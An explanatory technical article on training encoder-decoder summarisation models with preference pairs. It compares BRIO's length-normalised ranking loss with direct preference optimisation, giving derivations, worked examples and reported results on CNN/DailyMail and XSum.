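# Direct preference optimisation and BRIO-style ranking losses for training sequence-to-sequence generators

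## Encoder-decoder generators and training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and BRIO both take a text generator that can already do a job, such as summarising a news article, and improve it by training on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same source text, a better one (the winner) and a worse one (the loser). BRIO comes from summarisation research, and *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to two existing models, BART and PEGASUS. DPO appeared in May 2023 as a way to fit chatbots to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Most experience with DPO therefore comes from a different kind of network than the one BRIO was designed for.

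### How an encoder-decoder model writes

In an encoder-decoder, or sequence-to-sequence, model, the encoder reads the whole source text and turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. The decoder writes the output from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens written so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one, the decoder adds it to the output, and the process repeats until the rule picks a special end marker.

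Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, built their large model with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and each decoder layer uses cross-attention to draw on the encoder's final layer. They pretrained the model to restore text after masking 30% of the tokens, often replacing a whole run of words with a single mask, and shuffling the sentences. Google presented T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 was pretrained on a similar gap-filling task, and it handles every task by taking text as input and producing text as output. Its input begins with a short instruction such as "translate English to German:", and it writes even classification labels as words. *PEGASUS* (2019) adapted gap-filling to summarisation by training a model to write the main sentences missing from a document. The model could then learn a new summarisation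 dataset from as few as 1,000 examples.

Today's leading models are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers reads the prompt and continues it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both designs from scratch at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models did about as well and ran more efficiently. Efficiency is much of their appeal today. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes a 330-million-parameter encoder-decoder that turns typed requests into changes of Windows settings on the user's machine. On one mobile chip, it produced tokens 4.7 times as fast as a decoder-only model of similar size. Google DeepMind still releases open encoder-decoder models, most recently those that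 Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, adapted from the decoder-only Gemma 3. Researchers also still use older ones. *HistXLS* (2026), for example, fine-tunes multilingual relatives of T5 to summarise historical documents across languages. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), encoder-decoders remain competitive on tasks whose output is a constrained rewrite of the input, such as summarisation, translation and grammar correction.

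### Cross-entropy training

To turn a pretrained model into a summariser, engineers collect source texts together with reference texts, which are target outputs that a person usually wrote. They then train the model to give each token of the reference a high probability. For a source $x$ and a reference $y^*$ of $l$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{l} \log p(y^*_j \mid x,\, y^*_{<j}),$$

where $y^*_{<j}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $j$. A token that gets probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30. This is cross-entropy training, or maximum likelihood training. BART and T5 both rely on it for fine-tuning, and it is the starting point for DPO and BRIO alike.

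Each prediction in the formula depends on the reference's earlier words rather than the model's own, which is called teacher forcing. This makes training fast and stable, but it also causes a mismatch that matters later.

### Picking an output by probability

The probability of a complete output is the product of its token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-probability:

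$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j}).$$

In practice, a program can't compute this number for every possible output and return the output that scores highest, because there are far too many outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the possible translations of up to 20 words already outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

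Beam search is the usual shortcut. With a beam width of 4, the program keeps the four partial outputs with the highest log-probability so far. It extends each by every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability, and keeps the best four. Outputs that have reached the end marker are no longer extended but still compete for the four places. The search stops once the top output is complete. A width of 1 is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time and was the default in the T5 experiments. Lewis and colleagues used a width of 5 for BART's summaries. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that random sampling has since become more common for open-ended text because it gives more varied results. Beam search is still used where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026) gives translation and summarisation as examples.

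Comparing outputs by a plain sum has an awkward side effect. The log of a probability below 1 is negative, so every extra token lowers the total, and short outputs tend to win. The standard remedy is a length-normalised score, which divides the sum by the output's length, or by a power of that length:

$$f(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}.$$

Take two made-up outputs. A has four tokens, each with probability 0.5, and B has eight tokens, each with probability 0.6.

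| Output | Tokens | Sum of logs (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2.77 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| B | 8 | −4.09 | −1.44 | −0.51 |

B is more probable per token, but A has the higher summed log-probability. Dividing the sum by the full length puts B ahead, while dividing by the square root of the length leaves A narrowly ahead. The order flips when the length exponent α is about 0.56, so the choice of α determines which output scores higher. Length normalisation also matters in training, because BRIO uses length-normalised scores and DPO uses plain sums.

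In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), raising the length-correction parameter α from 0 to 0.8 improved English-to-French translation from 30.3 to 31.2 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. After the model was trained further on a reward for whole outputs, the choice of α hardly mattered, with scores between 32.0 and 32.2. The need for a length correction therefore seems to depend partly on how the model was trained.

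Stahlberg and Byrne showed how severe the length problem can be. They devised a slow but exact search that always finds the output with the highest log-probability, and ran it on an English-to-German translation model. The most probable output was the empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, and BLEU fell from 30.3 under beam search to 2.1. Beam search had worked only because it missed these outputs. Length normalisation brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search with it still scored 36.4 against 37.0 for plain beam search on the part of the test set where they could run the comparison. These were 2019 models without BART-style pretraining, so the percentages may not hold for BART. But a test described below shows that in BART, too, the most probable output can differ from the best one.

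### Exposure bias

During training, the decoder continues a reference text, but during use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, which it was not trained to do. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gave an early account of it. One odd word may create a context unlike those seen in training, making another odd word more likely.

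Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, bound the error a model can accumulate as it generates text. If its average error per token is ε when it continues reference text, its total excess error over T generated tokens lies between Tε, if errors do not compound, and T²ε, if they compound as badly as possible. With ε at 0.02 and 50 tokens, the range is 1 to 50. They measured this growth on GPT-2, a small decoder-only model that continued Wikipedia passages to as many as 512 tokens, and found it close to the quadratic upper bound. Accumulation increased the model's errors by about 61% under greedy decoding and 39% under plain sampling.

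Others doubt that the problem is so serious. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether distortions build up along a text, but adds that models' other faults could justify moving away from likelihood training. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors need not compound steadily in a network that can look back over everything it has written. However, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) finds that errors still accumulate in a current 4-billion-parameter model that learned from the reasoning of larger ones.

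For encoder-decoder models, the most relevant evidence comes from translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that exposure bias was partly responsible for hallucinations when the test texts came from a different domain than the training texts. A method that trains on the model's own outputs reduced these hallucinations, even where it did not improve results on in-domain texts. A model is probably less likely to drift when writing a short summary, with access to the source throughout, than when freely generating a 512-token continuation, so exposure bias is a real but modest reason to train differently.

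### Two imperfect outputs

A second shortcoming of cross-entropy training, more directly relevant to preference pairs, is that it treats all alternatives to the reference token as equally wrong. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the budget". Two other possible third words are "passed" and "rejected", but the training target gives "approved" probability 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing, which Lewis and colleagues used for BART, takes a tenth of the target probability from the reference token and spreads it evenly over the other tokens, so "passed" and "rejected" still get the same tiny share. If the model ends up giving "passed" the higher probability, it has learned to do so from patterns in other examples.

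Google's translation engineers had already pointed out in 2016 that likelihood training does not rank incorrect outputs, because they never appear in training. To measure the consequence, Liu and colleagues generated several candidate summaries of each news article with BART and took the best and worst by ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with its reference. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, the best summaries averaged 53.99 and the worst 33.48. Despite this large gap, BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After BRIO training, the figure was 79.63%.

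That weakness undermines beam search, which compares candidates only by probability. When Liu and colleagues widened BART's beam from 4 to 100, giving it more summaries to choose from, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.29 to 42.79.

### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair supplies the missing order. Making one takes two outputs and a critic, meaning whatever decides which of them is better.

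The cheapest critic is an automatic metric. Liu and colleagues ranked their candidates by ROUGE, which costs almost nothing but needs a reference text for every source. It also compares wording rather than meaning. In the example above, "The council passed the budget" and "The council rejected the budget" share exactly the same words with the reference, so ROUGE would call them a tie. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations, can in principle tell such cases apart. Liu and colleagues tried both as critics:

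| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| BART before BRIO | 44.29 | 27.38 |
| BRIO, pairs ordered by ROUGE | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| BRIO, pairs ordered by BERTScore | 47.53 | 32.59 |

Each critic improved the other's score almost as much as its own, which suggests that the gains did not come from crudely exploiting one metric. But both metrics measure closeness to the same reference text, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what readers would like.

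Human raters can judge qualities that no reference captures, such as whether a joke is funny, but their time is expensive and they disagree with one another. Engineers can train a network, called a reward model, on human choices so that it scores new outputs without anyone reading them. They can also prompt a large language model to read both outputs and name the better one. Neither method needs a reference text for each new source, but both pass on any biases in the model that judges the outputs, such as a bias towards longer answers.

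The source of the outputs also matters. In BRIO's summarisation experiments, the pretrained generator produced the candidates, using a version of beam search that forces variety among them. Training on these pairs gives the model some practice with text it is likely to write, which teacher forcing does not provide. DPO datasets often contain outputs from earlier or entirely different models. Lambert reports that, apart from DPO's effect on the probabilities themselves, this is the main reason researchers propose for why such methods trail reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new outputs as it trains. Newer variants of DPO therefore sample new outputs during training and have a critic judge them. Either loss can be used with outputs from any source, so a fair comparison of DPO with BRIO has to train both on the same pairs.

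### Two uses of the same pair

DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO training (unrelated to a reference text). It trains the model to increase the log-probability of the preferred output, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected output.

BRIO compares the length-normalised scores of the two outputs directly, without a frozen copy of the model, and applies a penalty whenever the preferred output's score does not exceed the other's by a set margin. It also continues cross-entropy training on the reference text so that the model keeps its ability to generate text.

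These descriptions do not show how similarly the two methods change a model, and the losses need a closer look before any results make sense. It is also unclear which method produces better text, and whether training with one and then the other improves on stopping after the first. Lambert thinks that, for DPO and its relatives, the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. If this also holds for encoder-decoder models, the differences between methods should be small and easy to confuse with differences in the pairs. Only one experiment, on humorous paraphrases with BART, compares DPO and BRIO directly. The remaining evidence concerns related losses, single tasks or decoder-only models.

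## How BRIO trains a generator to rank its own outputs

BRIO training raised BART's accuracy at ranking an article's best candidate summary above its worst from about 55% to 80%, but these pairs are easy to rank. Liu and colleagues also had both models score 16 candidates per article and measured how well the order of the scores matched the order by ROUGE-1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BART reached 0.05 on its own candidates and BRIO reached 0.18 on its own. On candidates from PEGASUS, BART reached 0.12 and BRIO 0.28. BRIO still gets much of the order between the best and worst candidates wrong.

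### The forerunner: a separate scorer

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had tried to solve the problem with a second network in *SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021). They used BART to generate 16 candidates for each article and trained RoBERTa, an encoder that cannot generate text, to choose among them. RoBERTa encodes the article and each candidate separately, and the candidate's score is the similarity between the two encodings.

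They tested this on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose published highlights serve as reference texts. BART's normal output averaged 44.39 on ROUGE-1, while the best of the 16 candidates averaged 54.36. The candidates RoBERTa selected averaged 46.67, which is a little under a quarter of the way from BART's normal output to the best candidate.

BRIO keeps most of the SimCLS ranking loss but drops RoBERTa as the scorer. It bases each candidate's score on the probability BART assigns to it, so training BART to score candidates also changes the text it generates.

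### The algorithm

Training starts from a model that can already summarise, such as a BART model after cross-entropy training on CNN/DailyMail.

1. For each training article, the model writes 16 candidates by diverse beam search. This method splits the beam into groups and penalises a group for choosing tokens that earlier groups chose at the same step. Ordinary beam search tends to return near-copies, which would leave little to rank.
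2. ROUGE compares each candidate with the reference text and sorts them from $y^{(1)}$, the best, to $y^{(16)}$, the worst.
3. The model computes its length-normalised score for every candidate.
4. A hinge loss penalises each pair in which the better candidate does not lead by a large enough margin. The optimiser adjusts the model to reduce this loss together with the cross-entropy loss on the reference text.

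The first two steps take place once, before training, so the candidates stay the same while the model changes. With $f(y)$ as the length-normalised score defined earlier, the ranking loss adds up the penalties for all pairs:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(y^{(j)}) - f(y^{(i)}) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr).$$

Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. For a single pair of neighbours in the ranking, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the sum reduces to

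$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - [f(y_w) - f(y_l)]\bigr).$$

The made-up outputs A and B from the previous section scored −0.69 and −0.51 with α at 1. If λ is 0.1 and the metric ranks B higher, the loss is zero because B's lead of 0.18 already exceeds the margin. If the metric instead ranks A higher, the loss is 0.28, and training pushes A's score up and B's down. The strength of this push doesn't depend on the size of B's lead, and the push stops once A leads by 0.1.

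In the full list, most candidates should score above some candidates and below others. The fifth-best, for instance, should score below four and above eleven. The factor $(j-i)$ makes the required margin grow with the gap in rank. If every candidate leads the next by at least λ, the first leads the third by at least 2λ, and every other pair meets its margin in the same way. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the 16 scores are in the right order and neighbouring scores are at least λ apart.

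The complete loss is

$$L = L_{\text{xent}} + \gamma L_{\text{rank}},$$

where $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the reference text and γ sets the weight of the ranking.

### What the margin means

Liu and colleagues used different settings for CNN/DailyMail and for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries:

| Dataset | Margin λ | Length exponent α | Ranking weight γ |
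|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.001 | 2.0 | 100 |
| XSum | 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 |

The margin λ for CNN/DailyMail is a hundred times smaller than the one for XSum, but the length exponent α makes it stricter in effect. For two outputs of the same length $n$, a lead of λ in score is a lead of $\lambda n^{\alpha}$ in log-probability. With 25-token summaries on XSum, that lead is 0.69, so the higher-ranked candidate has to be about twice as probable as the one just below it. With 60-token summaries on CNN/DailyMail, it is 3.6, so the higher-ranked candidate has to be about 37 times as probable.

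An exponent of 2 also favours long outputs. Suppose two candidates of 60 and 70 tokens both have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. Their scores are −0.0083 and −0.0071, so the longer one leads by more than λ despite the equal averages. Liu and colleagues took α from each model's existing beam search settings to keep scoring consistent between training and use.

A later version started from a ratio of probabilities instead. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, wanted each candidate to be at least twice as probable as the next one down, four times as probable as the one after that, then six times, and so on. For neighbours, this means

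$$\log P(y_w \mid x) - \log P(y_l \mid x) \ge \log 2.$$

To correct for length, they divided each sum by the length of its own output, and the margin by the average length of the reference texts, $\bar{L}$:

$$\frac{\log P(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log P(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} \ge \frac{\log 2}{\bar{L}}.$$

If both outputs have length $\bar{L}$, multiplying by $\bar{L}$ gives the first inequality, so the winner must be at least twice as probable. If both have some other length $n$, the winner must be at least $2^{n/\bar{L}}$ times as probable.

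When candidates differ in length, the margin does not correspond to a fixed probability ratio. If the average length is 90 tokens, the margin is 0.0077. A 100-token winner with an average log-probability of −0.50 per token clears this margin against an 80-token loser that averages −0.51. But the winner's total is −50 and the loser's is −40.8, so the winner is about 10,000 times less probable. "Twice as probable" is therefore a good description only when the candidates are of similar length. The exact margin matters little, since Liu, Shi and colleagues found that training was insensitive to it.

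### Scoring without writing

The 2022 experiments included two variants. BRIO-Ctr uses the ranking loss alone, and BRIO-Mul adds cross-entropy. BRIO-Ctr can score summaries from another model, but it can no longer write usable ones itself.

The ranking loss depends only on each candidate's total score. A candidate can rank first because of a few tokens while the probabilities of its other tokens get worse. The ranking would still be correct, but a decoder that picks one token at a time needs sensible probabilities at every step. The ranking loss also doesn't directly constrain outputs outside the 16 candidates. Cross-entropy loss trains the model on every token of the reference text, and Liu and colleagues argue that this keeps the probability balanced across the whole sequence.

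They varied the weight γ on CNN/DailyMail to find the right mixture:

| Ranking weight γ | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1000 | 46.83 |
| Ranking loss only (BRIO-Ctr, choosing among BART's candidates) | 47.28 |

A weight of 100 on the ranking loss worked best. This large weight partly compensates for the small scale of the scores. With α at 2, the log-probability of a 60-token summary is divided by 3,600 before it enters the ranking loss. At a weight of 1000 the results get worse, as one would expect if the cross-entropy term had become too weak to preserve the quality of the model's writing. Higher weights also sped up training, and the model reached its best results in less than one pass through the data.

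### The 2022 results

BRIO-Mul improved ROUGE-1 on all three news datasets that Liu and colleagues tested it on. The starting model was PEGASUS for XSum and BART for the other two.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.29 | 47.46 | 55.78 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 47.61 | – |
| BRIO-Ctr | 47.28 | 48.13 | 55.98 |
| BRIO-Mul | 47.78 | 49.07 | 57.75 |

BRIO-Ctr and SimCLS both use one model to generate candidate summaries and a second to select one, but BRIO-Ctr performed better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to using BART for both generation and scoring, since the scorer then starts with what BART has learned about summarising. BRIO-Mul did better still, and it needs no second model at inference.

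Beam search gives the clearest sign that the ranking itself improved. Widening the beam from 4 to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points but raised BRIO-Mul's from 47.78 to 48.23, with a gain at every width in between.

BRIO-Mul can still generate text, so it can produce new candidates for another round of training. A second round raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.23, to 48.01. Liu and colleagues' code page lists another BRIO model that reached the same score after a single round; the difference was that its training text kept its capital letters.

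BRIO gives some of its benefit even with a small training set. Training on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles raised ROUGE-1 to 45.81, and training on 1,000 XSum articles raised it to 47.95, though smaller XSum samples did not improve on the starting model. Both models had already learned to summarise from the full datasets, so these results apply to adjusting a finished summariser, and a new task may need far more data. Each article also provides more training signal than usual, since 100 articles with 16 candidates each yield 12,000 pairs to compare.

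Ranking can correct faults that cross-entropy training cannot. For example, 331 of the 11,490 reference texts in the CNN/DailyMail test set contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links. BART learned to use the phrase, which appeared in 96 of its summaries. BRIO-Mul never used it, probably because candidates with the phrase seldom got a high ROUGE score and so ranked low. BRIO-Mul also copied less from the article. About 24% of the word pairs in its summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 9% for BART and 49% for the reference texts.

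Training on whole outputs also improved the calibration of single-token probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's average confidence was 74% and its accuracy 37%, while BRIO-Mul's were 67% and 43%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as expected calibration error, fell from 0.41 to 0.27 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.24 to 0.14 on XSum. A token counted as right only if it matched the reference text, so a good paraphrase counted as an error and both models look more overconfident than they were.

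All of these gains call for caution, for two reasons. First, the baselines were the starting models with no further training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of extra training. Second, ROUGE was both the critic that ordered the pairs and the main measure of the result. BERTScore, the other critic they tried, relies on the same reference texts.

Those reference texts turned out to be a weak standard. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) collected 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC and showed readers summaries by BRIO, GPT-3 and a third model. Readers strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though it had received only a one-line instruction and BRIO had been trained to resemble its reference texts. Yet on standard test sets, GPT-3's summaries scored about 7 points lower than those of earlier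 leading models on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence.

### Language models as critics

Liu, Shi and colleagues responded by replacing both the reference texts and the critic. They first trained BART on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, then continued with either cross-entropy or BRIO on 100 to 1,000 further examples, keeping the cost of calls to the large model similar for both methods.

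"On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References" tries two ways of ordering the eight candidates for each article. GPTScore is the average log-probability per token that a large model assigns to a candidate. GPTRank prompts a large model with the whole list and asks it to explain its judgement before ranking the candidates.

With GPTScore as the critic, BRIO training on just 100 examples raised BART's average score to −0.318, close to the −0.271 of the large model's own summaries. Cross-entropy training reached only −0.420, although its summaries shared more words with the large model's. BRIO had trained BART to score well with the critic rather than to reproduce the wording of a particular text.

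The researchers themselves compared summaries of 50 articles. In their judgement, BRIO with GPT-4 as critic matched or beat cross-entropy training on GPT-4's summaries in 39 cases, and cross-entropy training matched or beat BRIO in 17, with ties counted for both. Against GPT-3.5, the original BART matched or won in 2 of the 50 cases, BART after cross-entropy training on GPT-4's summaries in 18, and BRIO in 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from better reference texts, and ranking added a smaller but useful amount. These numbers are rough because the judges agreed with one another only 55% of the time.

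GPT-4's judgments were not consistent either. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries in the prompt, its preference changed in about half the cases. It also rated one BRIO model above GPT-3.5, while the human judges slightly preferred GPT-3.5. A high rating from GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of quality in a model trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, measured the same weakness in GPTRank. Agreement between repeated rankings of the same summaries was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it dropped to 0.17 when they shuffled the list before each run. *SCURank* avoids this dependence on list order by using a language model only to split each candidate into short statements of fact. A program then groups statements with the same meaning and scores candidates higher for facts that many other candidates also contain, with a correction for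 length.

They trained BART with BRIO under several critics. Unlike the 2022 experiments, theirs included a model that trained on all the same summaries with cross-entropy alone. The ROUGE-1 scores below are averages over five or ten runs:

| Critic | CNN/DailyMail, candidates from one model | CNN/DailyMail, candidates from nine models | XSum, candidates from nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 42.3 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
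| ROUGE | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| BERTScore | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| GPTRank | 43.0 | 43.8 | 44.2 |
| SCURank | 44.3 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

When the candidates came from one model, training with any of the critics improved on cross-entropy alone. When they came from nine strong models, most of that advantage disappeared, and on XSum only SCURank kept up with cross-entropy alone, although all the models trained with ranking scored higher on BARTScore, a metric that uses a BART model's probabilities to rate text. The advantage possibly shrank because nearly all of these candidates were good, so imitating every one of them already worked well and their order carried less information. The test sets had only 54 and 53 articles, and some scores varied by more than a point between runs, but this is still the fairest available test of what ranking adds. It suggests that BRIO's benefit depends on having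 candidates of clearly different quality and a critic that can distinguish them.

### Later changes to the loss

Other papers reuse BRIO's loss with few changes. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022), which introduced a related family of losses called SLiC, includes it as one of four options. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) uses it outside summarisation, to train a model that translates sentences into formal logic. That model's score is the plain average log-probability per token, and cross-entropy again preserves its ability to write. To try to reduce hallucinations, *BRIDO* (2025) keeps the loss but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another as well as to the reference text.

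The margin is flawed because it depends on rank and ignores how much better one candidate is than the next. Suppose three candidates have ROUGE scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.35. BRIO requires the first to lead the second by as much as the second leads the third, although the first two are nearly tied. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection Curriculum for Abstractive Text Summarization*, made the margin a tenth of the difference in ROUGE, which gives 0.001 for the first two and 0.014 for the last two. Training a finished BRIO model further with this margin raised its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail to 48.17, compared with 48.01 for a second round of ordinary BRIO training. They then dropped the articles that were too easy or too hard for the model and trained on the rest in order of difficulty, which raised the score to 48.62, a larger gain than the new margin had given.

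## How DPO trains an encoder-decoder model

BRIO's loss was designed as a penalty for every case in which a better candidate doesn't score higher than a worse one. DPO's loss is instead derived, in a few lines of algebra, from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots.

RLHF usually has three stages. Engineers train a generator with cross-entropy, fit a reward model to human choices between pairs of outputs, and then use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise the reward of the generator's outputs. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a single loss on the pairs can replace the last two stages.

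### The goal and its exact solution

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for output $y$ to source $x$, $P$ the model in training and $P_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The last stage of RLHF looks for the model that achieves

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The first term is the average reward of the outputs the model writes. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model:

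$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\bigr) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and never negative. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for divergence. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on, and because the generator could otherwise end up writing the same high-scoring output every time.

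Both terms are averages over the model's own outputs, so they fit into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now consider a model that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

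The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log P_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta = \log P^* + \log Z$, and putting this into the minimum leaves

$$\min_{P}\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P \,\|\, P^*\bigr) - \log Z(x).$$

Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $P$ equals $P^*$, so $P^*$ is the best possible model.

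As an illustration, imagine a source with only three possible summaries:

| Summary | Reward | Reference model | Best model, β = 1 | Best model, β = 0.5 | Best model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Adequate | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| Good | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the best model still writes the vague summary more than a quarter of the time, because the reference model gives it a high probability. With β at 0.1, the reward almost completely outweighs the reference model's probabilities.

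For real text, nobody can compute $P^*$ this way, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output.

### From rewards to choices

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example with β at 1, the implicit rewards of the three summaries are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, each below the true reward by $\log Z = 0.77$. The unknown normaliser $Z$ shifts every reward for the same source by the same amount, so it does not affect the differences between them.

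Those differences are all that a standard model of choice needs. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper, assumes that the probability of choosing the winner over the loser is

$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a summary whose reward is one point higher than another's is preferred 73% of the time. A two-point difference raises this to 88%. When we substitute the formula for the reward into this model, the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel, leaving only probabilities that a program can compute.

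DPO then puts the trainable model $P$ in the place of $P^*$ and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{-m}\bigr).$$

DPO uses the logistic loss that statisticians use to fit yes-or-no outcomes. It needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each of the preferred and rejected outputs under both the model being trained and the reference model.

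BRIO ranks 16 candidates at once, and DPO can do something similar. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for ranked lists from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all $K$ outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $s_k$ is the implicit reward of the output in place $k$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

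With two outputs, this is the ordinary DPO loss. According to Lambert, few people use the list version. A simpler option is to split each ranking into pairs. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues made six pairs from each ranking of four outputs.

### How far the derivation reaches

Using the implicit reward does not restrict what DPO can learn. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for one source changes neither the choices between outputs nor the best model, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function is interchangeable with exactly one of the form $\beta \log (P/P_{\text{ref}})$, as long as the reference model gives every output some probability.

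However, the result describes an ideal end point. It assumes that $P$ can take any shape and that the pairs contain enough information to determine the reward. In practice, a network trains on a limited number of pairs for a limited number of steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL penalty as entering implicitly, through the reference model. The program never calculates the divergence, and the loss covers only the outputs in the pairs, so it does not directly keep the probabilities of other outputs from changing.

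The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that choices are partly random, as human choices are. But a metric such as ROUGE always ranks the higher-scoring output first. The model can fit a choice that never varies only if the reward difference is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of β.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the loss achieves the original goal on a task where they knew the true reward. They had GPT-2 Large continue the opening words of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to reward positive text. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO was trained on the classifier's true scores.

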